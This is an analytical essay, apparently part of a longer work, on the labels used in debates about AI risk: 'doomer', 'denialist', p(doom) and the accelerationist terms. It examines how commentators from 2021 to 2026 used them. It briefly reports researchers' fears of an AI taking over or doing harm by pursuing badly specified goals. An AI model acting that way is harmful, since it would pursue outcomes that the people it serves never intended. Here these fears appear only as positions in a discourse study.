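The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further than Baum in treating scepticism as a problem to solve. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he compared doubts about AI risk with doubts about other scientific findings, looked for their "root causes", and proposed ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. He used "skepticism" in the title but listed "AI Risk Denialism" as a keyword.

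Yampolskiy also collected insults that sceptics had aimed at AI safety researchers, including "crazy", "megalomaniacal", "AI weenies" and "alchemists". Dreyfus had earlier used "alchemists" for a different group, the people who promised intelligent machines.

The insults gave researchers who worried about AI reason to feel mistreated, but they don't show that the sceptics were wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, sorts the sceptics' views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which treats every view on the list as a mistake. Sorting them by the claim each sceptic disputes, such as that superintelligence is possible or that it would be hard to control, would have left readers free to decide which objections were sound.

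### What the comparison with organised denial lacked

Baum's comparison had some basis. Large companies stood to profit from AI, some of their leaders dismissed the danger, and a think tank had told the public that warnings about it were hysteria. But there was no known equivalent of the tobacco companies' internal plans for recruiting scientists and manufacturing doubt, and many of the people building the technology took the danger seriously. Only two of the 45 projects in the survey that Baum cited dismissed concerns about the risks.

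The comparison also failed the consensus condition. Baum wrote that there was "rather little consensus" about superintelligence, and recommended that researchers try to build one based on the best possible analysis. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers were divided. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task, and a 20% probability to an "extremely good" one. About 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, so these figures are rough. They suggest that many experts considered the risk worth studying, so it was unfair to dismiss the subject as hysteria. But they fall far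 short of the agreement that would justify calling someone who doubted the risk a denialist.

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger wanted to direct technical work towards preventing human extinction. They listed "discourse impairment", meaning damage to people's ability to discuss AI and human survival, among four social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. Another was a race between developers that led them to neglect safety. If they were right, a label that stopped people from listening to one another could do harm whichever side used it, because both false alarms and false reassurance would be harder to correct.

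Nobody had measured whether labels deterred academics from working on extinction risk. Critch and Krueger thought that sensational media reports, which drew on science fiction, had deterred some. Atkinson's phrase "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" may have reinforced the association between extinction risk and science fiction, but the films and news stories would have deterred some researchers without it.

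## How "doomer" became the common word, 2022 to 2024

"Doomer" was internet slang long before people applied it to AI. By 2008 members of forums about peak oil, the point at which oil production starts to fall for good, were using it for people who expected society to collapse when that happened. Some of them used it for themselves, and not all had lost hope. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, told his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". In 2018 users of the message board 4chan made the doomer a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". He was one of several mocking caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". Jonathan Franzen's 2019 essay on climate change then introduced the word to people who had never visited such forums.

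The word "doomer" suggested someone gloomy who had given up, which makes it an odd name for people who sign open letters, lobby governments and do technical research to try to prevent a catastrophe.

### The spread of p(doom)

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI. For years it was shorthand in that community and among some AI researchers. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, posted an essay on LessWrong saying that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling advanced AI and should aim to die with "slightly more dignity".

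Some readers believe this essay, which discussed the remote odds of survival, led people to exchange their probabilities of doom, or p(doom). Yudkowsky disagrees, replying in an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. Another reader remembers people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for each other's p(doom) before the essay appeared.

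The term reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. An Australian news report that July said the term had started as a "dark in-joke". A year later, the rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

King argued that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a term that shows which group a speaker belongs to (*Stop talking about p(doom)*, 2024). He thought this helped the group's opponents, because a short insult such as "doomer" would easily beat a complicated argument about probability. He advised people to simply tell general audiences that AI is risky.

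### The letters and essays of 2023

It is unclear who first called somebody an AI doomer. The word was in headlines within weeks of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accused Tristan Harris, best known as a critic of social media, of fear-mongering. Harris and two co-authors had written in The New York Times that AI's "godlike powers" would "master us".

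The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a second letter on 30 May. It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The sentence proposed no policy, so people building the technology could sign it and continue their work.

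A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay arguing that AI would save the world. Fortune's *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) called his targets "doomers" in its headline. Andreessen divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups who gained from the American ban on alcohol. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him describing the Baptists as "naive ideologues" and the Bootleggers as "cynical operators" who end up with rules that protect them from competition. Neither category includes people who became worried after looking at the evidence. Similarly, Diethelm and McKee's list of motives for denialism leaves out people who looked at the evidence and were not convinced by it.

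Andreessen (2023) gave reasons as well as labels. He described AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and dismissed the idea that software and robots will "spring to life" and decide to murder everyone. This is a good answer to the films he mentions, but a weaker one to researchers such as Stuart Russell, who fears that a machine could do harm without coming alive, by pursuing badly specified goals.

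### "e/acc", "decel" and the OpenAI board

Opponents of the doomers had meanwhile named themselves "effective accelerationists", or "e/acc". The name began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users as a play on "effective altruism", the charitable movement to which many people worried about AI belonged. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile. In a second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023, he listed "existential risk" among the names of a long campaign against technology, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By that standard, anyone who delays AI is an accomplice to killing, a harsher judgement than "doomer".

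Accelerationists called people who wanted to slow down "decels". The word is short for "decelerationist" and rhymes with "incel", an internet name for bitter young men without girlfriends. Critics of the industry called its promoters "boosters", an old American word for people who talked up their home towns. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, declined to join either side. In November 2023 he proposed "d/acc" for people who want to speed up technologies that protect against dangerous ones. The "d" stands for "defensive", among other things.

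On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Some of the directors had links to effective altruism, and many people on social media concluded that doomers had staged a coup against an accelerationist. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone.

OpenAI's board had made Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, interim chief executive for those few days. Commentators called him a doomer because he had put his p(doom) between 5 and 50% and said he favoured slowing AI down. But Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown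 of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review, so people may still dispute the finding. But the account of the dismissal as a fight between doomers and accelerationists spread before anyone outside the boardroom had evidence for it.

By then "doomer" was also an ordinary headline word. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* appeared in the week after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. It allowed that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but said that others were exploiting them. In August 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, used the word in Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, written with Zachary Arnold. The article urged "doomers" and "ethicists" to stop attacking each other while companies and investors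 prepared to fight regulation of any kind. Toner had more reason than most to resent the word, so her use of it suggests that it had become hard to avoid. Within another year government officials were also using it, in a less kindly way.

### Four views under one name

Critics use "doomer" for people who think extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on, likely, or nearly certain. The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 expresses only the first of these views. In a survey that year, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Critics also use the word for people who think AI development should stop, which is a view about what to do and doesn't specify a probability of extinction.

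People also use the term more loosely, which adds to the confusion. According to AISafety.info, "AI doomer" has been applied to the belief that AI will put artists out of work, and even to the belief that AI "is doomed to stay at a low capability level". The second use is close to the opposite of the usual one. AISafety.info also describes many AI doomers as optimistic about technology in general, with AI as an exception.

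The following people have all stated a probability of "doom". They did so in different years, and they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

| Person | Stated p(doom) | What the person wanted or did |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | Called for a worldwide halt, and refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | Organised the one-sentence statement; his organisation's lobbying arm backed a Californian bill on safety testing |
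| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% overall, but over 50% on his own impression | Signed the statement but not the pause letter |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Runs an AI company, Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | about 10–20% | Signed the pause letter, and founded an AI company the same year |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | under 0.01% | Opposed regulating AI research |

The probability is a fair guide to the policy a person supports at the two ends of the table, but not in the middle. Hinton and Musk gave about the same overall figure, but only Musk signed the letter asking for a pause. Hinton said he did not sign because Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped.

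A person's p(doom) is not enough to determine which policy they should support. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if a government does nothing, and *p*₁ the probability if it imposes a pause. The benefit of the pause depends on *p*₀ − *p*₁, which has to be weighed against the pause's drawbacks. Someone who puts *p*₀ at 90% but thinks a pause would not lower the risk has no reason to want one, while someone who puts *p*₀ at 10% and thinks a pause would halve the risk may want one badly. A single p(doom) gives *p*₀ at best, and it is often unclear whether the speaker has already taken into account what governments will do.

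News reports can also repeat the figure without its definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. A British newspaper reported this as a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'", though he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

Critics of the movement infer the whole group's policy views from its beliefs. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that slowing AI down is the only policy most doomers agree on. Readers on LessWrong replied that nearly all of these people also want more research on controlling AI, and that most of the policy organisations involved work on things like transparency and international agreements, which do not depend on slowing AI down.

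Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. He complains that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models", and that the figure works socially like a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Some readers objected that this question doesn't specify whose policy he means, or how low the risk would have to fall before extinction counted as prevented. Others defended asking for a more exact probability, such as the chance of an AI takeover, because no one can plan to prevent a takeover without it. But the complaint that p(doom) hides what people want done is sound, and Bensinger tries to address it by proposing separate terms, such as "AGI eventualists", for views about whether and when to build AGI.

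### The argument over saying "doomer"

The 2023 post against the word "doomer", which appeared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three objections. The main one is that the word turns a conclusion into an identity, so that anyone who changes their mind also has to leave a tribe, and people outside the tribe become "not-doomers". The second is that outsiders chose the word, often to mock. The third is that the word is ambiguous: the writer had assumed a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions.

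The post recommends saying what one means, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom", or "AI pessimist" if a short phrase is essential. It says the longer phrases are clumsy, but that this may be an advantage because it makes talking about people more trouble than talking about arguments.

Many of the commenters were unconvinced. One used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs found among readers of LessWrong and staff at MIRI, and said that "AI pessimist" covers only one of them. Another noted that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are deeply pessimistic about AI but scorn the idea that it will kill everybody, so "AI pessimist" would put them in the wrong group. A third wrote that the group had left itself without a usable name. Its members used to speak of "AI safety", until Yudkowsky decided that the phrase had come to cover too much and began promoting "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people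 adopted. Critics were told that "AI safety" was inaccurate and "doomer" was rude, and the commenter, if forced to choose, would "pick rude".

This is the best of the replies, because somebody will name a movement that spends millions of dollars on lobbying. It justifies having a short word for the movement, but not using that word to describe what a particular person believes. "She thinks extinction is likely" is only slightly longer, and it is either true or false.

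Other commenters doubted that the choice of word mattered. One blamed the tribal feeling on the way social media rewards people for performing to their followers, and expected a change of vocabulary to have a negligible effect. Another predicted that the critics would shrug and say "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When asked whether anyone had said that, he remembered a meme that had enraged one critic, but could not find it. Neither the post nor the replies offered measurements. The experiments on nouns such as "carrot-eater" support the post's claim about how readers see the labelled person, but do not show whether the label makes that person's own opinion harder to change.

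Some people adopted the word themselves. According to one commenter, staff at several AI safety organisations in Berkeley used it in conversation as a neutral description of a cluster of views. Others adopted it on Twitter to save space, or in defiance of somebody who had used it against them. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira calls himself an AI doomer on his internet show, *Doom Debates*, and asks his guests for their p(doom). According to the post, a group can make a name less hurtful by adopting it, but this would leave the main problem in place, because an identity people are proud of is no easier to revise than one given to them as an insult.

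### "Doomerism" as a decoy

A different charge concerns the effects of talking about doom, whatever the speakers are called. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, which The Atlantic also ran under the title "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", Wong (2023) described the signatories of the May statement as "merchants of artificial intelligence" warning about the might of their own products. Wong argued that warnings of extinction are a form of hype, because they advertise how powerful the products are, and that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

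The first was common that spring. New Lines Magazine made it in the headline *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The computer scientist Cal Newport later coined the phrase "doom trolling" for frightening messages from technology companies, Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* reports. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk can make a company's technology sound sophisticated, help it recruit staff and attract investors, and encourage expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford. It can also benefit the media, because frightening stories hold readers' attention.

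These benefits are real, but they do not show that the speakers are insincere, let alone wrong. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before there was a product to advertise, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. "Decoy" is also a loaded label, because it presupposes that somebody means to mislead.

The charge has better support when it doesn't assume bad faith. Palladium argues that the doomers spread the belief that a supremely powerful AI was possible, and so inspired the companies they now fear. It reports that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met the company's founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and that a foundation concerned about AI risk directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. That may well be true of the boom that followed ChatGPT, but it seems less true of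 the industry's early history.

The accusation of distraction is easier to test. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned its priorities and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. If attention is limited, a headline about extinction should make readers worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

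*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi said that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

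This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary readers have a fixed supply of worry, but it does not settle the whole charge. The critics were often complaining about the attention of legislators, the money of foundations and the careers of young researchers. Legislators have limited time, even if survey respondents can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. The experiments also used only a few headlines, so they could not reproduce the effect of a year of them.

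In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in such a scenario. If so, these warnings might be a poor way to build support for preventing extinction, even if they do little to weaken campaigns against AI's present harms.

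Wong kept the word "doomer" but came to take the people it described more seriously. The subtitle of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) called the industry's apocalyptic voices more panicked but also "harder to dismiss".

### Attempts at a better map

Several writers tried to give a fuller picture than one of doomers against everybody else. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed three factions in a 2023 essay for The New York Times, reposted on Schneier's blog as *AI Risks*, and advised readers to identify each faction by its vocabulary. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and fear extinction. "Reformers" talk about ethics or integrity and want to deal with racist policing software, biased hiring and badly paid data workers. "Warriors" talk about security and competition with China, some out of real concern and others for money.

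The map includes people whom the usual quarrel leaves out, but its authors belong to one of the factions. They say they agree with the reformers, whose worries they call "well documented and urgent", and they describe the doomsayers' case as "hype" and a "misguided bet with our future". They also mention Musk's reported views on who should have children, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A reader of the blog complained that this looked like an attempt to discredit the concern by association. The reader also objected to calling extinction a far-off worry, since many forecasters by then expected human-level AI within ten years.

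Some people also fit these categories badly. Schneier and Sanders use Altman as an example of the warriors because he asked for rules against criminals and terrorists that would suit large companies, but he had signed the statement on extinction four months earlier.

Bristow and colleagues gave up on sorting people into factions and instead listed the questions they disagree about: whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether publishing a model's inner workings for anyone to use is dangerous. Answers to these questions may be correlated, but many people hold combinations that match neither of the familiar camps. The paper also listed many other groups, including e/acc, d/acc, security professionals, open-source programmers and people in poorer countries, and reprinted several maps by other people,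 all of them different.

Bristow and colleagues also record what each camp calls the other. Researchers on AI ethics have described the fear of extinction as "fearmongering", a "fetish" and a kind of religion. Some say it is rooted in eugenics, and group its supporters under the acronym "TESCREAL", which stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Safety researchers have dismissed the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues". The dispute was so heated that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

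Their approach describes individuals more accurately than any single word can, but it is much harder to use. A journalist with one line to introduce a guest cannot report the guest's position on a dozen questions. Bristow and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They explain at length why "ethics" and "alignment" are misleading names for the two stereotypes, then use both words, capitalized, for the rest of the paper.

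## "AI denialism" and the charge of hype, 2025 to summer 2026

Until late 2024, the newest labels in the AI dispute, such as "doomer" and "decel", described people who feared the technology. By the end of 2025, some people who were impressed by AI had settled on "denialist" as a name for those who were not.

### Casey Newton's two camps and Benjamin Riley's nine groups

Newton set out his division of AI's critics in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* on 5 December 2024. He used "real" to mean that generative AI was a genuine innovation likely to support a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The spending is the weakest evidence because, as Newton admitted, investors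 had also put a lot of money into cryptocurrency.

Newton accused the "fake and sucks" camp of "staring at the floor", meaning that they collected a model's failures while its makers fixed them. Marcus had made fun of GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, and GPT-4 later answered his questions correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies train their models on published examples, so a model may pass those and still fail on slight variations. Anyone can check this by writing new variations.

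Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but called his arguments "extremely useful" to people who do. He quoted none of those people and made Marcus their representative. Others can exploit an honest sceptic's arguments, as Seth Baum had noticed, but that is a reason to criticise the people who exploit them.

The next day Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the division into two camps a false dichotomy. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, though not soon, and language models to remain in use as one tool among many. He would bet a lot that language models were reaching their limits, but he would not bet "the entire species" on it, and he thought that even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason to prepare at once. Newton had therefore used Marcus to represent a camp that supposedly saw nothing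 to prepare for, although Marcus wanted urgent preparation for dangerous AI.

Riley replied with a list of nine groups and asked, for nearly all of them, whether their members really thought AI was fake or sucked.

| Group | Example | What its members mainly believe | Is AI fake, or does it suck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell | Language models match patterns well but are poor at reasoning about new problems | No |
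| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko | Models can reproduce the surface of language without understanding it | No |
| Critics of AI art and writing | Ted Chiang | Art expresses something essential about being human | No |
| Critics of AI in education | Audrey Watters | Schools are buying another overpromised product, which may replace thinking | No |
| Social critics around the research institute DAIR | Timnit Gebru | AI can serve as a tool of oppression | Not fake, but bad for society if nobody resists |
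| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron | AI's business model and its effects on workers are terrible | "Kind of" |
| "The Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but will not kill everybody | No |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison | The limits of AI are worth studying and fun to find | No |
| Gary Marcus | Himself | He overlaps with several of the other groups | No verdict |

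Only the neo-Luddites come close to Newton's description. When Riley pressed Newton for sceptics other than Marcus, he named Zitron and the blog *Pivot to AI*, both from that group.

Riley is a sceptic himself and a friend of Marcus, and he based the list on his own impressions. But the people on it can correct him, and Willison wrote that Riley's description of the technical sceptics sounded right. However, the list stretches "sceptic" to cover people who like AI and use it in their research, so the word no longer indicates much about a person's opinion.

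Other replies were more hostile. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, turned Newton's title against him. "Useful idiot" is an old political insult for someone who serves a cause without understanding it, so applying it to Newton presupposes that he was serving the AI industry. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* complained that people cast critics as Luddites, a name its writer considered an honour. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, agreed with Newton that AI was real but thought the hype was manufactured. The journalist Max Read saw Newton's essay as an early sign of a backlash against AI's critics, who had been reacting to exaggerated promises.

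### The disappointing launch of GPT-5

The critics' case seemed to grow stronger in August 2025. Sam Altman had been raising expectations for months, and OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would make ChatGPT a PhD-level expert. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quotes Willison, who had tried it early, calling it "my new favorite model". Many ordinary users disagreed and posted examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

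GPT-5 was several models under one name, some of which answered at once while others took longer to reason. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) gives this as one likely reason for the poor reception. Software chose which model answered each question, so many people may have judged GPT-5 by its quickest and weakest model. Others were upset because OpenAI had withdrawn older models that they had treated as therapists or friends. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

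Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman accepted OpenAI had botched the GPT-5 launch but still expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He also told reporters that in a bubble, "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". Then an MIT survey found that 95% of companies' generative AI trial projects were failing, and American shares lost about $1 trillion, though Fortune (2025) notes that investors had other worries too.

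People soon conflated the complaint that GPT-5 was disappointing with complaints that AI had stopped improving and that AI companies were overvalued. GPT-5's launch was good evidence only for the first. One poor product does not show that research has stalled, and a company's shares can be too expensive while its technology improves.

### Rosenberg and the first stage of grief

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, answered these complaints in *The rise of AI denialism*, which Big Think published by the beginning of December 2025. He called the talk of stalled progress, bubbles and "AI slop" (a contemptuous term for AI output) "both absurd and dangerous".

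He had good evidence that AI was still improving. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI could write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list. AI systems could do this many years sooner. In the 2025 finals of an international university programming contest, OpenAI's system got a perfect score and beat every human team.

Rosenberg argued that the public believed AI was stalling because society was entering denial, "the first stage of grief". In his view, people could not face losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. In another version of the essay, for VentureBeat, he called the story of an AI bubble "a societal defense mechanism". The journalist Michael Specter had similarly described, in his book *Denialism*, a segment of society "often struggling with the trauma of change" that prefers a comfortable lie.

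Grief could explain why people hold a mistaken belief, but only after someone has shown that the belief is mistaken. Rosenberg showed this for the claim that AI had stopped improving. But he also called people "denialists" for insisting that machines will never rival human creativity or emotional intelligence. On those questions he wrote only that there is "no proof" that AI will not surpass people, and that he was unsure humans would keep an edge. If he was unsure, the people who disagreed with him were not denying an established fact.

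He also gave no evidence about anybody's state of mind. If he were right, the people most disturbed by the idea of superior machines should be the most likely to say that progress has stalled, which a survey could test. Opinion polls from the following spring don't fit his account very well. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including large majorities of Republicans and Democrats. People in denial about AI's progress would be unlikely to complain about its speed, although some may have meant that companies were spreading a bad product too fast.

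The lawyer Richard Stevens replied to Rosenberg in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He argued that "denialist" is useful mainly to the person who says it, who can declare victory without answering anyone's argument. He noted that Rosenberg had named no denialists, and that the essay slid from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a common reaction to bad news. In his view, somebody who said "AI systems never improve" would be a denialist, but most critics make narrower complaints, and calling them denialists "poisons the well" by prejudicing readers against them before they are heard.

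Stevens was right about the slide and the missing names. He was less fair in suggesting that Rosenberg had dodged the argument, since Rosenberg had offered the survey and the programming contest as arguments. He also claimed that such accusations "smear thoughtful critics as mentally disordered", but grief is not a mental disorder.

Others questioned Rosenberg's motives instead. On a discussion forum where C C (2025) posted extracts from *The rise of AI denialism*, a reader pointed out that Rosenberg ran an AI company and accused him of "trying to bolster his own tech bubble". The accusation explains away Rosenberg's opinion just as he had explained away the public's. It also fits him poorly, because he had been warning about superintelligence for more than a decade. According to Voices of VR, he argued the side against AI in a debate at a technology conference in 2026. He called people denialists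 because he wanted them to prepare for the danger.

### Mounk's three forms of denialism

The political scientist Yascha Mounk was more specific about what people were denying. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he described three kinds of article he kept finding in respected newspapers and magazines.

Mounk considered articles that portray AI as incompetent the purest denialism, since anybody who tried a chatbot could see that they were wrong. He admitted that chatbots invented quotations when he asked them to find real ones, but compared people who dwell on such failures to a man who watches an acrobat juggle torches on a unicycle while playing the violin, and complains that the acrobat is no Paganini. He also criticised an essay in The New Yorker whose author called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT.

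Others dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that Emily Bender co-wrote. It means the models string words together according to probability, without understanding them. Mounk accepted that they work by prediction, but argued that a machine that does in seconds what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. He added that human thought may also rest on matching patterns. A programmer who commented on the essay rejected that comparison, saying people learn little by rote beyond the alphabet and times tables.

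The remaining articles argue that AI will have little effect on the economy. Mounk answered that the internet transformed the economy even though the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, and that companies need time to reorganise around a new technology. In medicine, for instance, regulations and doctors' interests slow the use of AI, however well it diagnoses patients. He expected machines that combine mental and physical skill in the "relatively near future", and thought they would threaten both office and manual jobs.

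Mounk's replies are reasonable, but "denialism" suits only the articles about AI's incompetence. Whether a system that predicts words can understand them depends partly on what "understand" means, which philosophers still dispute. The economic question was about the future, and Mounk agreed that the promised productivity gains were so far "conspicuous by [their] absence". He was calling people denialists for expecting that absence to continue. He also described some of these opponents as "distinguished economists", so there was no consensus for them to deny.

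### The fear of "capability denial"

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction feared that the public's refusal to believe in AI's abilities, which they called "capability denial", would reduce the pressure on governments to regulate the technology. Nearly every argument for extinction risk assumes that AI will become extremely capable, so those arguments sound ridiculous to somebody who thinks AI is useless.

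They expected people who dislike AI to doubt what it can do. People who hate a product tend to think it bad in every way, and if they avoid it, they never see it improve. Companies that exaggerate what their products can do make this worse, because customers learn to distrust every claim. In the gloomiest forecast, deniers would act like flat-earthers and dismiss videos of capable robots as fakes. The suggested remedy was to talk less about extinction and more about what AI can already do.

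The evidence for this trend was mostly anecdotes from social media and conversations with strangers, and those who proposed the idea admitted the evidence was weak. Axios reports that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. But disliking AI had evidently not made people indifferent to controlling it, since most Americans also thought it was moving too fast, and the backlash was showing signs of slowing the industry.

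"Capability denial" is at least a clearer name than "AI denialism", because it specifies what the person denies. It does not fit someone who thinks AI is powerful but safe.

### "The AI Con" and the charge that everybody is selling hype

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the opposite accusation in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that the people promising a wonderful future and the people warning of catastrophe were both selling hype. They defined hype as making a person or technology seem so important that you "absolutely need to buy or invest in" it early or miss out. They called artificial intelligence "a con", meant to make money for a few people by taking other people's work and data and replacing good services with poor imitations.

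Bender and Hanna began with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, asked a group of experts for their p(doom). The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. They called talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that distracts people from real harm and makes the technology look godlike. For comparison, they described the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence to a picture of a thief. They said the probability of doom was already very high for some citizens of Detroit.

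According to a net.wars review, *The AI Con* (2025) accuses doomers of using "fake scenarios" to frighten people and boosters of resisting regulation.

Bender and Hanna were right that warnings can advertise a product. But "con" implies an intent to deceive, and they admitted that some of the sellers "seem to believe their own marketing". They thought this mattered little as long as the marketing worked, but a person who sincerely believes a false claim is making a mistake rather than running a con. The charge also fits academics such as Stuart Russell, who was at Schumer's meeting, less well than it fits company executives. The wrongful arrests are serious whether or not AI could also cause a catastrophe, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that ordinary readers can worry about both.

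Bender and Hanna approved of some uses of the technology, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine. Rosenberg's word "denialist" would therefore not describe them well if it meant someone who thinks nothing sold as AI works.

### Three claims and the test for denialism

Camargo adopts a definition of denialism that requires both a well-founded consensus and deliberate tactics. Munro and colleagues say the label should be applied carefully because people detest deniers, so a false accusation can do real damage, and because such accusations may reduce trust in scientists.

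The general claim that **present systems are incapable** already looked false after the programming contest that Rosenberg cited, and by December 2026 it plainly was. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's own community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Readers can therefore see that the proof is correct without deciding whether Claude "understands" mathematics.

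Some researchers have ruled out academic work by AI in general. Olivia.science's *Critical AI*, for example, says that AI is "not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". If "qualitative" means "of good quality", the proof refutes this claim. The researchers could reply that "actual" academic work needs a human author, but that would be what Charles Stevenson called a persuasive definition.

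Narrower complaints about AI are often correct, including Mounk's complaint about invented quotations. A critic who says that AI is unreliable at a particular task may have better evidence than the person who calls them a denialist.

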